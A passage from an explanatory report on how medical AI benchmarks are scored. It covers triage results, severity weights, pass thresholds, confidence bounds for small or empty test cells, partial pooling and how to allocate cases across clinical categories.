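| Patient-style, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The rate of under-triaged emergencies tripled from the best format to the worst, while the overall score varied by less than 6 points. Only four of the 60 vignettes are clear emergencies, so even a large change in their results barely affects the overall score. Anyone who checked only that score would have concluded that the format made little difference.

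The under-triaged answers in free text were less alarming than the 50 percent rate makes them seem. All of them received the letter for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the responses typically told the patient to get seen that day and to go to the emergency department in some cases, such as after a high blood sugar reading. A physician reviewed a small sample and found this advice appropriate for the two emergency answers in it, and did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

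This criticism weakens the claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies, but it doesn't establish that the product is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and they acknowledge that changing the format may have changed the advice as well as its score. Their search for a cause also produced mixed results. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, three models chose the letter for emergency care in at most 24 percent of runs, but recommended emergency care every time in free text. With the original vignettes, however, free text made the emergency results worse.

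According to Medical Economics, an OpenAI spokesperson also objected that people use ChatGPT Health for conversations with follow-up questions, whereas the study asked for one recommendation from one prompt. This is a fair reason not to treat the results as a failure rate in real use, but a patient who describes an emergency in a single message still needs a safe first answer.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared newer models on respiratory questions and found a similar concentration of errors among high-risk responses. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7 percent of all 150 responses and 8.0 percent of the 50 high-risk ones, while Grok 4.1 did so in 13.3 and 22.0 percent. High-risk responses were a third of the total but accounted for more than half of each model's under-triage errors. Part of this difference is unavoidable,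 because a model can't under-triage someone who is safe at home.

### Scoring rules that limit compensation

A case-weighted average is compensatory, so slightly better routine care can offset Model A's failures in emergencies. Non-compensatory scoring rules either prevent this offsetting or make it harder.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Case-weighted average | 88.2 | 88.0 |
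| Severity weights, with each emergency counting 24 times | 60.4 | 88.0 |
| Pass mark of 80 in every cell | fails | passes |
| Worst-cell score | 0 | 88 |

#### Severity weights

Severity weights make dangerous errors count more. NOHARM's main score gives mild, moderate and severe harms weights of 1, 8 and 24, so one severe error counts as much as three moderate ones. The score is still compensatory, because a model can offset a severe error by avoiding enough smaller ones.

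Choosing the weights is difficult. For Models A and B, any weight above about 1.1 for emergencies puts Model B ahead, so the exact number hardly matters. With more similar models, it could decide the ranking. Wu and colleagues chose 1, 8 and 24 because nearby weights produced almost the same ranking of models. That stability isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. NOHARM's separate rate of severe errors is easier to interpret because it doesn't require judging how much worse one harm is than another.

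#### Pass thresholds and ClinConsensus

With a pass threshold, strong results elsewhere can't make up for a score below the minimum. A rule that requires a model to reach the minimum in every cell is conjunctive, like a driving test that requires a pass in both the written and practical parts.

ClinConsensus, a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases from researchers at Alibaba, applies a threshold within each case. Every case has 30 criteria that physicians wrote or reviewed. As Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, explain, a response that meets fewer than ten earns nothing. If s is the number of criteria it meets, its score is

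max(0, s − 9) ÷ 21.

Meeting ten criteria therefore earns 1/21 of the marks, and meeting 30 earns full marks. The researchers set the threshold at ten because physicians who answered 285 of the cases met an average of 10.2 criteria.

The score that Zheng and colleagues describe as conjunctive is only weakly so, because meeting any ten criteria is enough to pass. A response can therefore omit a vital warning and still pass. The criteria also have equal weight regardless of how severe the error is, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. They say the threshold is not a general standard of clinical safety.

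The rule can even give a higher score to a model with more uneven results. Suppose one model meets 15 criteria in each of two cases, while another meets 24 in one case and six in the other. Both meet half of the criteria overall, but the consistent model scores 28.6 percent and the uneven one scores 35.7 percent, even though the uneven one fell below the threshold in one case. The rule denies credit for a few scattered points, but a very good response to one patient can more than make up for a failed response to another.

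This arithmetic also affects the benchmark's main finding. The 11 models met between 39.6 and 52.1 percent of the criteria, but their threshold scores were only 17.8 to 32.9 percent. Zheng and colleagues interpret the gap to mean that many responses earn isolated points without reaching the threshold. However, a model that met 52.1 percent of the criteria in every case would score 31.6 percent, slightly less than GPT-5.2's 32.9 percent. Most of the gap comes from the formula, which subtracts nine criteria from every response.

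The results for individual cases are better evidence of hidden failures. In 160 cases, no model reached the threshold. One of these cases involved a patient with suspected lung inflammation from cancer immunotherapy. The models met an average of 27.6 percent of the criteria, but all of them left out the specialized tests and treatment steps the patient needed. Topic scores are also useful, because they show that the models averaged 36.5 percent at extracting information from clinical documents but 17.8 percent on drug interactions and contraindications.

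#### The area of a polygon

PrIME-LLM, an index of clinical reasoning, combines results from five stages of reasoning in a different way. It places the five scores on the axes of a radar chart and measures the area of the polygon that connects them. With scores a, b, c, d and e between 0 and 1, the area as a share of the largest possible one is

(ab + bc + cd + de + ea) ÷ 5.

A zero on one stage lowers the area more than it lowers the mean. The area is a sum of five products, and each score appears in two of them, so a zero removes both. A model with full marks on four stages and zero on the other gets 60 percent of the maximum area, although its mean is 80 percent.

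But it also lowers the scores of models that make ordinary mistakes. A model that scores 80 percent on every stage gets 64 percent, only 4 points more than the model that fails one stage completely. A reader who sees only the 64 and the 60 would have no reason to suspect that the models' results differ so much.

The area also depends on the order of the axes. With two zeros and three perfect scores, the area is 40 percent of its maximum if the zeros are next to each other and 20 percent if they aren't, while the mean is 60 percent either way. The stages of clinical reasoning have a natural order, but a polygon also makes the last stage a neighbor of the first, for no clinical reason.

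#### The case against worst-cell scores

The simplest and strictest rule is to report only the lowest score among the filled cells, so that high scores in other cells can't hide a failure. Its main weakness is that a small cell can score low by chance. If a model were right 90 percent of the time in each of 34 cells with 12 cases apiece, its worst cell would show 75 percent or less in about 98 of 100 runs. A model tested on more small cells would usually appear worse, even if it performed equally well in all of them.

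Scoring a model by its worst cell also gives developers a much stronger reason than averaging does to leave difficult cells empty. Adding a cell can lower the worst-cell score but never raise it. If the developer of the invented benchmark deleted the emergencies, Model A's average would rise from 88.2 to 90, while its worst-cell score would rise from 0 to 90.

A worst-cell score makes sense only when the list of cells is fixed in advance and each cell has enough cases. Setting a pass mark for a few cells where errors could be fatal is often more practical. It limits the effect of chance and lets a buyer see which failures would rule a model out. Choosing those cells still takes clinical judgment.

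### Safety results can't include missing patients

All of these rules can only score cells that have results. Even a worst-cell score for MedPI would leave out medication advice in pregnancy, because that cell is empty. A developer could enter a zero there, but the zero would be an assumption about the model.

Trials with real patients have the same limit. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, with 100 adults before their urgent care appointments. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it for reasons such as possible clinical harm or an immediate risk that the patient would hurt someone. No physician had to stop a conversation, so AMIE would pass even if a single safety stop counted as failure.

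However, Brodeur and colleagues excluded patients who were known to be pregnant or who came about their mental health, and clinic staff had already determined that none of the participants needed emergency care. These were sensible precautions for an early trial, but they mean that the absence of safety stops is not evidence about how AMIE would respond to a pregnant woman with severe abdominal pain or a man who came because he was thinking about suicide.

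## What can be concluded from a cell with few cases or none?

Suppose a model makes no dangerous mistakes with MedPI's three patients who want lifestyle advice during pregnancy. Its observed failure rate in that cell is 0 percent, but a model that fails with half of all such patients would still have no failures in three cases one time in eight. Zero failures in so few cases therefore rules out very little, and an empty cell has no result. Evidence from other cells can sometimes narrow the uncertainty, but only under assumptions, which are least safe where a cell is medically unusual.

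### What zero failures rule out

Let p be a model's true failure rate in a cell. If the cases are independent, the chance that the model passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model has no failures in a cell of n cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate above which a result with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. Above about 30 cases, this bound is close to 3/n.

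| Independent cases, all passed | A group of this size in MedPI | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pregnancy, lifestyle advice | 63% |
| 6 | Breast cancer, medication advice | 39% |
| 12 | Lupus, medication advice | 22% |
| 24 | All diagnosis patients | 12% |
| 366 | All patients | 0.8% |

The bound in the last row doesn't apply to the cells above it. For example, a model that failed on half of the pregnancy patients and on no others would have an overall failure rate of 0.8 percent.

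The usual formula for error bars would show no uncertainty here. It gives the standard error of a pass rate q as √(q(1 − q)/n), which is zero when q is 100 percent. The formula is justified for large samples by the central limit theorem (CLT). In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show the same problem on a real test of tool use with 20 questions. In their simulations, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true pass rate only 92.5 percent of the time, even with 100 questions. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which stays sensible near 0 and 100 percent, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely. The choice between sound methods makes little difference, since for 12 clean cases the Bayesian method gives an upper bound of 21 percent instead of 22.

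The same formula applies to the AMIE trial, in which physicians did not have to stop any of 100 conversations. That result is compatible with safety stops in up to 3 percent of conversations with similar patients.

The bound of 63 percent applies only to cases similar to those tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions like them. A model that passes three cases out of three has perfect benchmark accuracy, but the bound concerns the wider set. For MedPI, that set consists of more patients from the same record-generating software, so the bound does not cover real pregnancies, which could be harder.

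### Why three conversations are not three patients

Fajardo and colleagues planned three conversations per patient, which would give each pregnancy cell nine. Using n = 9 in the formula would lower the bound from 63 to 28 percent, but the cell would still contain only three patients. If one patient's history contains a drug interaction that the model hasn't learned, the model will probably miss it in all three conversations.

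Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of conversations per patient and ρ measures how alike the results for one patient are. At ρ = 0, they are no more alike than results for different patients. At ρ = 1, every conversation with a patient has the same result. Dividing the number of conversations by D gives the effective number of independent cases. The table applies this to a cell with 12 patients and three conversations each.

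| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of cases | Approximate bound after zero failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18 | 15% |
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 22% |

Each extra conversation with the same patient adds less information than the one before. With ρ = 0.5, even an unlimited number of conversations with the same 12 patients would be worth only 12 ÷ 0.5 = 24 independent cases.

The right value of ρ depends on the task. NIST gives an example from two sets of reasoning problems on which the models it tested averaged about 83 percent. On word problems about a table of penguins, scores were fairly consistent when a question was repeated but varied a lot between questions. On problems about logical fallacies, scores varied more across repeats and less between questions. Repeating questions would therefore add more information for the fallacy problems than for the penguin problems.

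An analyst can't estimate ρ from a clean cell alone, because every result in it is the same. The clustered standard error, which Bowyer and colleagues also tested, has the same problem and shrinks to zero when every case passes. The analyst can instead estimate ρ from cells with some failures or, more cautiously, count patients rather than conversations.

Counting cases instead of responses can change the bound greatly. ChatGPT Health missed none of the four classic emergencies in 128 responses. If those responses were independent, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 2.3 percent. If responses to the same emergency always agreed, there would effectively be only four cases, and the bound would be 53 percent. The right bound is probably somewhere in between, but it depends much more on the four emergencies than on the 128 responses.

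Other fields have the same limit. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes studies of wearable devices with 8, 9 and 24 people, and warns that frequent measurements of the same people do not replace independent participants. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit in benchmarks for AI agents. Most of the benchmarks they studied tested models with only two or three scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because new tasks can't show how models would perform with other scaffolds.

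### Mistaking noise for a weak specialty

Cells with few cases can also make a model look worse than it is. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, gave five models 321 sample questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The tests took place in early 2025, so the models are old, but the way the researchers interpret the results is still common. DeepSeek-R1 answered 297 questions correctly (92.5 percent), and each of three OpenAI models answered 253 correctly (78.8 percent).

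The researchers also compared ten specialties, which together account for 186 of the questions. They report "significant disparities" in infectious disease and psychiatry, where the OpenAI models scored between 60 and 70 percent. Infectious disease had 12 questions, so a score in that range means 8 correct answers. Psychiatry had 15, so it means 9 or 10, and the color scale on the researchers' chart starts at 67 percent, which suggests 10. The table shows the Wilson intervals for these scores, with a hypothetical perfect score in immunology for comparison.

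| Questions | Correct | Score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 253 of 321 | 79% | 74–83% |
| Psychiatry | 10 of 15 | 67% | 42–85% |
| Infectious disease | 8 of 12 | 67% | 39–86% |
| Immunology, if all were correct | 8 of 8 | 100% | 68–100% |

Both low scores are compatible with the models' overall accuracy of 79 percent and unsurprising in a comparison of ten specialties. If a model were right 78.8 percent of the time in every specialty, about three runs in four would still include at least one specialty with a score of 67 percent or less, and about four runs in ten would include at least two.

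The comparison with DeepSeek is no firmer. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 answered all 15 psychiatry questions correctly and an OpenAI model missed five. If the two were equally good at psychiatry, a split as lopsided as five to none would happen about 6 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent cut-off even before correcting for testing ten specialties. For infectious disease, a split of four to none would happen 12.5 percent of the time.

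The variation between specialties may not be real, although Zhou and colleagues suggest that it may reflect the models' training data and architecture. Their finding that the models were comparable in immunology is just as uncertain, because eight questions could easily fail to show a large difference.

Some studies draw conclusions from even fewer questions. *Performance of large language model in cross-specialty medical scenarios* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 50 cases from 12 specialties, about four each. It reports a "notable weakness in Rheumatology" for Claude 3 Sonnet, which averaged 3 points out of 10 on diagnosis in that specialty. With four cases, a score of 0 instead of 10 on one case lowers the average by 2.5 points. The paper also attributes the model's high score in obstetrics to training on professional guidelines, but so few cases can't establish that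 the model was unusually good at obstetrics.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained evaluation of large language models in medicine*, classified 41 models as having mastered or not mastered each of 22 medical subjects. Forty of the 41 mastered neuroscience, which had only three questions. A model could answer all three correctly and still have a true failure rate of up to 63 percent. None mastered liver disorders, which the researchers interpret as a substantial gap. But that result comes from only 15 questions, the same ones for every model, so a flaw in the questions or in the method of classification would affect all 41 models. Because even the strongest models were classified as not having mastered the subject, there is good reason to check for such a flaw.

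### Partial pooling

The best reason to think that DeepSeek-R1 was better at psychiatry is its large lead over all 321 questions. Partial pooling makes use of such evidence. It combines a cell's own score with a prediction from the other cells, and it relies more on the prediction when the cell has few cases. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use the formula

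estimate = (A × own score + V × prediction) ÷ (A + V).

V is the variance of the cell's own score due to chance, and A is the variance of the true cell scores around their predictions. A cell with few cases has a large V, which pulls the estimate toward the prediction. When the true scores differ a lot from their predictions, A is large and the estimate stays closer to the cell's own score.

An OpenAI model scored 66.7 in psychiatry, and the simplest prediction for that cell is the overall score, 78.8. With 15 questions, the sampling variance V is about 111. If true scores typically differ from the overall score by 10 points, A is 100 and the estimate is 73. If they typically differ by 5 points, A is 25 and the estimate is 77. The analyst has to estimate A from the other cells, which is hard when there are few of them or when they also have few questions.

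Fogliato and colleagues tested partial pooling by drawing small samples from large benchmarks, including a set of Indian medical entrance questions, and comparing the estimates with scores on the full data. On average, its squared error was 30 percent lower than that of simple subgroup averages, and its confidence intervals were about 20 percent narrower. The reduction in error was smaller for larger subgroups, typically 19 percent with 10 questions in every subgroup and 14 percent with 50.

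Drug trials have a similar problem with small groups of patients. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) notes that readers tend to over-interpret extreme results in subgroups. It also cites evidence from pairs of identical trials that pooled estimates can predict better than separate ones.

#### Hierarchical models for AI evaluations

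Researchers are now adapting these methods to AI evaluations. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that fits hierarchical models, in which repeated answers are grouped by question, questions by subject, and subjects by broader domain. A low score in one subject then lowers the estimate for related subjects. The researchers designed the software to work even on evaluations with 20 or fewer results. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares this approach with three simpler ones and finds that methods that ignore the structure can produce spurious differences between models. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical estimates also changed least when the researchers reduced the amount of data. This stability is weaker evidence of accuracy than a comparison with known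 true scores, because an estimate can be stable when it relies heavily on its assumptions.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) includes an example in which a simple method misses a real difference between two models because one of three tasks has few questions. A hierarchical model reduces the effect of that task, but it relies on prior information about how models perform on it. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) replaces the usual single distribution of task scores with a mixture of several. With five attempts at each task, its estimates closely followed results from 80 attempts. A mixture could suit clinical matrices with a small group of unusually hard cells, because it need not pull every cell toward one average. However, the extra attempts in that test repeated the same tasks, so the result doesn't show that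 five attempts can replace new patients.

#### The risk for safety

Pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect one cell to differ from the others. This is a poor assumption for pregnancy. Suppose a model passes 90 percent of cases elsewhere but fails all three in a pregnancy cell. If true cell scores typically differ from the average by 10 points, V is 300, A is 100, and the formula gives an estimated pass rate of 67.5 percent. A beta-binomial model, which handles pass-or-fail results more exactly, gives 65 percent under the same assumptions. Either figure could be the best guess for one of many ordinary cells, but a reader who saw only that figure would not know that the model had failed every case in the cell.

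Fogliato and colleagues warn about this use of their method. The method minimizes the average error over all subgroups, so it may be a bad choice for someone who cares about only a few. Its 95 percent intervals contain the true score 95 percent of the time on average across subgroups, but this coverage isn't guaranteed for any particular subgroup. A safety report that uses pooled estimates should therefore show the raw counts beside them.

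Zhang and colleagues' method can make the score more precise for a cell that has many cases but few expert grades, without using data from other cells. Suppose clinicians grade 20 of 200 responses and an AI judge grades all 200. If the judge's average is 5 points higher for the 20 than for the full set, the clinicians probably graded an easier sample, and the method lowers their average to compensate. A judge that scores every response too high by the same amount doesn't distort the result, because the method uses only the difference between the judge's two averages. In tests on eight general benchmarks, the gain in precision was equivalent to having 2.7 to 11 times as many expert grades. But the method doesn't add patients, so it would do little for a MedPI cell with only three.

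### Impossible cells and untested cells

A cell may be empty because the combination makes no clinical sense, which statisticians call a structural zero, or because nobody wrote a case for it, which they call a sampling zero. A structural zero should be removed from the matrix because it has no true score to estimate. A sampling zero has a true score that the benchmark hasn't measured, and that score can still matter to patients when the average leaves it out.

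In MedPI, treatment advice at a routine check-up is arguably a structural zero, and medication advice in pregnancy is clearly an untested cell. The diagnosis cell for lupus is harder to classify. It looks impossible only because the matrix labels patients by their condition. Patients with undiagnosed lupus do see doctors about joint pain or a rash, so the cell would count as untested if the matrix labeled patients by symptom.

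### Predicting an empty cell from its row and column

The simplest model for filling in a matrix is additive:

cell score = overall level + reason effect + objective effect.

It assumes that switching from lifestyle advice to medication advice changes the score by the same amount for every encounter reason. The invented scores below show how this assumption produces an estimate for medication advice in pregnancy.

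| | Lifestyle advice | Screening | Medication advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven conditions with all three objectives | 80 | 78 | 74 |
| Pregnancy | 75 | 73 | no cases |

Pregnancy scores 5 points below the other conditions on both of its objectives, so the additive estimate for medication advice is 74 − 5 = 69.

Such estimates are possible only if the filled cells link the rows and columns together, a general rule that Hardy and colleagues prove for an additive model. If a line is drawn between a reason and an objective for every filled cell, the data can separate the two kinds of effect if the lines connect all the reasons and objectives into one network. MedPI easily meets this condition, because all nine reasons have lifestyle-advice cases and anxiety has cases for all five objectives. The model estimates 13 quantities from 34 cell scores: one overall level, eight differences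 between reasons and four between objectives.

If the pregnancy patients had wanted only lifestyle advice, and no other patients had wanted it, their cell would have no link to the rest of the matrix. A low score could then be due to pregnancy or to lifestyle advice, and the data could not separate the two. A Bayesian model would still produce an estimate, but as Hardy and colleagues point out, its starting assumptions can't create evidence about unconnected parts of the matrix.

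An estimate from a connected matrix can still be imprecise. The estimate of 69 depends on six pregnancy patients. If scores typically vary by 20 points between patients, chance alone gives it a margin of about 16 points either way, from 53 to 85, even if the additive model is exactly right.

#### When reason and objective interact

The additive model fails if reason and objective interact, meaning that a particular combination is easier or harder than its row and column suggest. The full equation has another term:

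cell score = overall level + reason effect + objective effect + interaction.

An empty cell provides no direct data on the interaction. If the true score for medication advice in pregnancy were 40, the interaction would be −29, but the scores in the filled cells would not change.

There are good medical reasons to expect an interaction here. Lifestyle advice in pregnancy is in many ways the same as for other adults, but drug advice can reverse because a standard treatment may harm the fetus. A model could correctly identify drugs that lower blood pressure and give sensible advice about exercise in pregnancy, yet still recommend an ACE inhibitor to a pregnant woman, as happened in the case from Lumos AI's women's health benchmark. Testing either skill alone would not reveal the mistake.

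To fill the seven empty diagnosis cells, the additive model would estimate the effect of diagnosis only from patients with anxiety or depression and apply it to asthma, lupus and the rest. The estimates for all seven cells would be too low if the language models did badly only because of the word "anxiety" in the prompt, and too high if physical illnesses are harder to diagnose by chat. Either way, the errors would be in the same direction, so they would not cancel in the average.

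A hierarchical model can allow for interactions by estimating their size from the filled cells. Interactions were substantial in Hardy and colleagues' data on AI agents, where overall differences between models had a standard deviation of 0.78 on the study's statistical scale and departures from those differences on particular benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.52. If interactions in MedPI were typically 6 points, the range for medication advice in pregnancy would widen from 53–85 to about 49–89. The wider range still assumes that the empty cell's interaction is typical of those in the filled cells, and there are medical reasons to doubt that.

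### Worst-case bounds

The safest approach assumes nothing about the empty cells except that their scores lie between 0 and 100. If w is the share of the weight on empty cells and S is the average of the filled ones, the overall average lies between

(1 − w)S and (1 − w)S + 100w.

Suppose a model averages 78 over MedPI's 34 filled cells. With all 45 cells weighted equally, its overall average would be (34 × 78 + 11 × 0) ÷ 45 = 59 if it scored 0 in all 11 empty cells, and (34 × 78 + 11 × 100) ÷ 45 = 83 if it scored 100 in them. The range is 24 points wide because the empty cells have 24 percent of the weight. More cases in the filled cells would not narrow this range, and uncertainty about the 78 would widen it.

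The range does depend on which empty cells count as real gaps.

| Empty cells treated as untested | Cells in the matrix | Possible overall average |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 45 | 59–83 |
| 9, leaving out diagnosis and treatment at a check-up | 43 | 62–83 |
| 3, leaving out every diagnosis cell and treatment at a check-up | 37 | 72–80 |

The third row has by far the narrowest range, but it is the hardest to defend because people with undiagnosed asthma or seizures do seek a diagnosis. Calling a cell impossible can therefore make a score look more certain than it is. So clinicians should decide which cells are impossible before anyone sees the results.

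The possible range of the overall average also depends on the weight of the empty cells. If only 2 percent of a clinic's requests fall into empty cells, a score of 78 on the rest means an overall average between 76 and 78. For an antenatal clinic where 40 percent of requests concern medicines and those cells are empty, the same score gives a range of 47 to 87.

Worst-case bounds are too wide to settle most comparisons between models. With 11 of 45 cells empty, one model's average score in the filled cells would have to be more than 32 points above another's to guarantee an overall lead. The bounds on an empty cell's own score are 0 and 100.

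### When similar cells justify a narrower range

A competent model is unlikely to score 0 in all 11 empty cells, so a narrower range is often reasonable. For example, if the average for the empty cells is within 15 points of the average for the filled ones, the overall average is between 74 and 82, but the 15-point limit is difficult to justify.

One way to test predictions for empty cells is to hide each filled cell in turn, predict its score from the rest, and compare the prediction with the real score. If the predictions are usually within 5 points, that supports a narrow range for empty cells of the same kind. The scores that Fajardo and colleagues released are sufficient for this test. But only two of the 34 hidden cells would involve pregnancy, and each of those predictions could draw on just three pregnancy patients. Hiding cells at random is also a poor test of predictions for a cell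 that is empty because its cases are difficult to write or grade.

Judging whether results from one cell apply to another with few or no cases takes clinical knowledge. A model's performance on lifestyle advice for eczema is probably a fair guide to its performance on lifestyle advice for psoriasis, because good answers need much the same information and the likely mistakes are similar and rarely dangerous. Its performance on medication advice for asthma tells us much less about medication advice in pregnancy, where the most serious mistake is harming the fetus, which can't happen in most asthma cases. The narrower range is therefore easiest to justify where the stakes are low.

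It also helps to ask how low the scores in the empty cells would have to be to change a decision. If a hospital requires an overall average of 70, a model that averages 78 in the filled cells would fall short only if it averaged below about 45 in the 11 empty ones. Seven of those 11 are diagnosis cells, and the very low scores for differential diagnosis in MedPI make such an average much more plausible, though differential diagnosis is only part of a diagnosis score.

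Even a small number of real cases can be more useful than a better statistical model. The audit of six consumer benchmarks found 44 questions about medicines in pregnancy or breastfeeding. If those questions were independent and a model answered all of them without a dangerous error, the upper bound on its failure rate for similar questions would be 6.6 percent. The questions would test knowledge that the additive model has to assume, but they would not fill MedPI's empty cell, because answering a written question is easier than discovering during a consultation that the patient is pregnant.

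## How should cases be distributed when a benchmark is built?

Statistical methods can do little for an empty cell, but developers can fill it while they are still writing the cases. Their budget is limited because clinicians have to write or check every case, so extra cases for one cell usually leave fewer for the others. Dividing the cases to make the average as precise as possible is a poor way to find rare dangers, but developers can put more cases in the dangerous cells and correct the average afterwards.

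### Four ways to allocate 300 cases

Suppose a developer can include at most 300 cases in a benchmark for a service whose requests fall into ten cells. Nine cells are ordinary and equally common. The tenth, medication advice in pregnancy, makes up 2 percent of requests, and a mistake there could cause severe harm.

Proportional allocation distributes cases according to each cell's share of demand, which gives the pregnancy cell 6 cases. Equal allocation gives every cell 30. Allocation by risk distributes cases in proportion to each cell's share of demand multiplied by the harm an error could do. NOHARM weights severe harms 24 times as heavily as mild ones. If a pregnancy error is weighted 24 times as heavily as any other error, the pregnancy cell gets 99 cases.

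The fourth method, Neyman allocation, minimizes the sampling error in the overall average. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains, it assigns cases in proportion to a cell's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the results within it:

nₕ = n × NₕSₕ ÷ (N₁S₁ + N₂S₂ + … + NₖSₖ).

Here n is the total number of test cases and nₕ is the number in cell h. Nₕ is the cell's size in real demand, and Sₕ is the standard deviation of its results. For pass-or-fail results, Sₕ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the cell's failure rate, so results vary most when a model fails half the time.

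The table assumes that the model really fails 10 percent of ordinary cases and 5 percent of pregnancy cases.

| Allocation | Pregnancy cases | Cases per ordinary cell | Chance of seeing any pregnancy failure | Upper 95% bound if every pregnancy case passes | Margin of error on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 6 | 33 | 26% | 39% | ±3.4 points |
| Equal | 30 | 30 | 79% | 10% | ±3.5 points |
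| By risk | 99 | 22 | 99% | 3% | ±4.1 points |
| Neyman | 4 | 33 | 19% | 53% | ±3.4 points |

Neyman's formula gives the dangerous cell the fewest cases, because a cell with 2 percent of the weight hardly affects the average. Even if the model failed half of the pregnancy cases, the formula would assign only ten. It works well for estimating an average from few cases, but poorly for checking whether a rare cell is safe.

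It also requires the developer to know S before testing. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that estimating S from a small pilot can make the result less precise than spreading cases evenly. For example, if a pilot gives five passes out of five, the estimated S is zero and the formula assigns that cell no further cases.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, avoid a pilot by asking a smaller model each question ten times and estimating S from the inconsistency of its answers. With 70 graded answers, this reduced the squared error by up to 28 percent compared with random sampling. They also add a constant to the estimated S so that questions the small model answers consistently still get tested. This keeps any group's sampling rate from being much more than 1.7 times another's, unless rounding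 or size limits change the rates. They tested the method only on general, non-clinical benchmarks.

### Over-sampling a cell and weighting it back

Allocating cases by risk makes the raw average misleading. Suppose a different model fails 20 of the 201 ordinary cases and 40 of the 99 pregnancy cases. Its raw failure rate is 60 out of 300, or 20 percent, but pregnancy cases make up a third of the benchmark and only 2 percent of demand. Weighting each cell's failure rate by its share of demand gives 0.98 × 10.0 + 0.02 × 40.4, or about 10.6 percent.

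This is the same target weighting that a clinic can apply to any benchmark, and it makes each over-sampled case count for less. Liu and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is unbiased for any allocation that gives every group at least one randomly chosen case. An empty cell violates this condition, and so do cases that a developer writes or picks by hand, since they are not a random sample. With handpicked or handwritten cases, the weights correct only the mix of cells.

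In the example, increasing the pregnancy cases from 6 to 99 widens the margin of error on the overall failure rate only from 3.4 to 4.1 points. In return, finding no failures in the pregnancy cell rules out failure rates above 3 percent, rather than only those above 39 percent. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for any safety benchmark. With several dangerous cells, though, the ordinary ones would soon be left with few cases, so clinicians would have to decide which dangers warrant extra cases.

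### Where the target shares come from

The example assumed the 2 percent figure. Real developers need a source for such figures, and the possible sources give different ones. Visit surveys cover people who have already decided to see a doctor. An examination blueprint lists what a committee thinks a competent doctor should be able to do, so it can include a rare emergency that hardly appears in any survey.

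Chatbot logs are closer to the use that consumer benchmarks are meant to represent. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January 2026. A language model sorted them into 12 intents, such as symptom questions or insurance. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied the same intents to 15,555 health conversations from the donated histories of ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The Copilot figures below come partly from Microsoft's summary, *Health Check* (Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah).

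| Intent | Copilot | ChatGPT, four countries |
|---|---|---|
| General health information | about 40% | 28% in Brazil to 49% in Nigeria |
| Symptoms and test results | 11% | 15–18% |
| Fitness and lifestyle | 9% | 17% in India, 18% in Pakistan |
| Emotional wellbeing | 3–5%, depending on the time of day | 2% in Nigeria to 17% in Brazil |

Some of the disagreement may come from the samples. The ChatGPT users were paid crowd workers willing to share their histories, so they are unlikely to be typical of their countries. But the mix of questions also varies by device within one product. Copilot users ask about symptoms and conditions twice as often on phones as on desktops, while research and academic questions are three times as common on desktops. A developer who wants a benchmark to reflect "real demand" therefore has to specify which users and devices it represents.

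Even the share of conversations that counts as health use depends on the definition. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classed 5 to 12 percent of all conversations as about health, depending on the country. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found personal health information in 21 percent of the ChatGPT conversations it examined, but it counted disclosures, which can include someone's age in a question about exercise.

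Logs also mostly give shares along one axis at a time, which isn't enough to fill in a matrix. If 3 percent of requests come from pregnant people and 10 percent concern medication, requests from pregnant people about medication could make up anywhere from 0 to 3 percent of the total.

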